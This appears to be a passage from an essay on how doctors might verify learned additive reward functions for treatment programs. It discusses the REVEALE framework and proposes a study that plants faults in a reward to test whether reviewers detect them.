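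These guarantees are about the model's output. They hold whether or not the reward describes the doctors' goals, and they do not cover the treatments a program will choose. For rewards, the step that bounds a single curve may be the most useful part. It could prove, for example, that the pressure curve is never higher between 150 and 250 than it is at 80, but someone has to think of checking that.

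### Checking a learned reward

No study seems to have tested whether people can find faults in an additive reward. The intensivist reviewed the iAIRL reward, but that reward is not additive.

The nearest work is REVEALE, a framework designed for rewards learned from ranked demonstrations (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023, *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*). In the paper's example, a self-driving car learns from demonstrations that include people crossing with dogs, but never a dog alone. The car could have learned to stop only for a person with a dog, or to stop for either a person or a dog, because both rules fit the demonstrations.

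The person who gave the demonstrations picks some test situations, and the program reports its reward for each one and how much each feature contributed. If she rejects an explanation, the program shows her explanations from other rewards that also fit the demonstrations. She chooses the one closest to what she meant, the program updates its reward, and the process repeats until every test passes. Mahmud and colleagues report that this worked in five test domains, and that more demonstrations did not always improve the reward.

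An additive reward would fit well into this scheme. REVEALE normally estimates each feature's contribution with methods such as LIME, which approximates a model near one point, but a GAM's curves give the contributions exactly. Test situations would also direct a doctor's attention to a specific patient, such as one with a systolic pressure of 200, whom the doctor might not consider when looking over 29 plots.

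But the method assumes her feedback is accurate, and the doctors in Münster misjudged 17% of statements about much simpler displays. It also tests only the situations she thinks of, and it checks rewards rather than treatments.

Researchers could test directly, without much difficulty, whether doctors can find faults in a learned additive reward. They could plant faults in the reward, such as a rising tail or a curve three times too tall, and show it to three groups of doctors. One group would see only the plots, a second would also compare pairs of patients, and a third would also see the treatments chosen by a program that maximizes the reward. Some doctors should get a reward without planted faults, so that researchers can measure how often doctors object to a good one.
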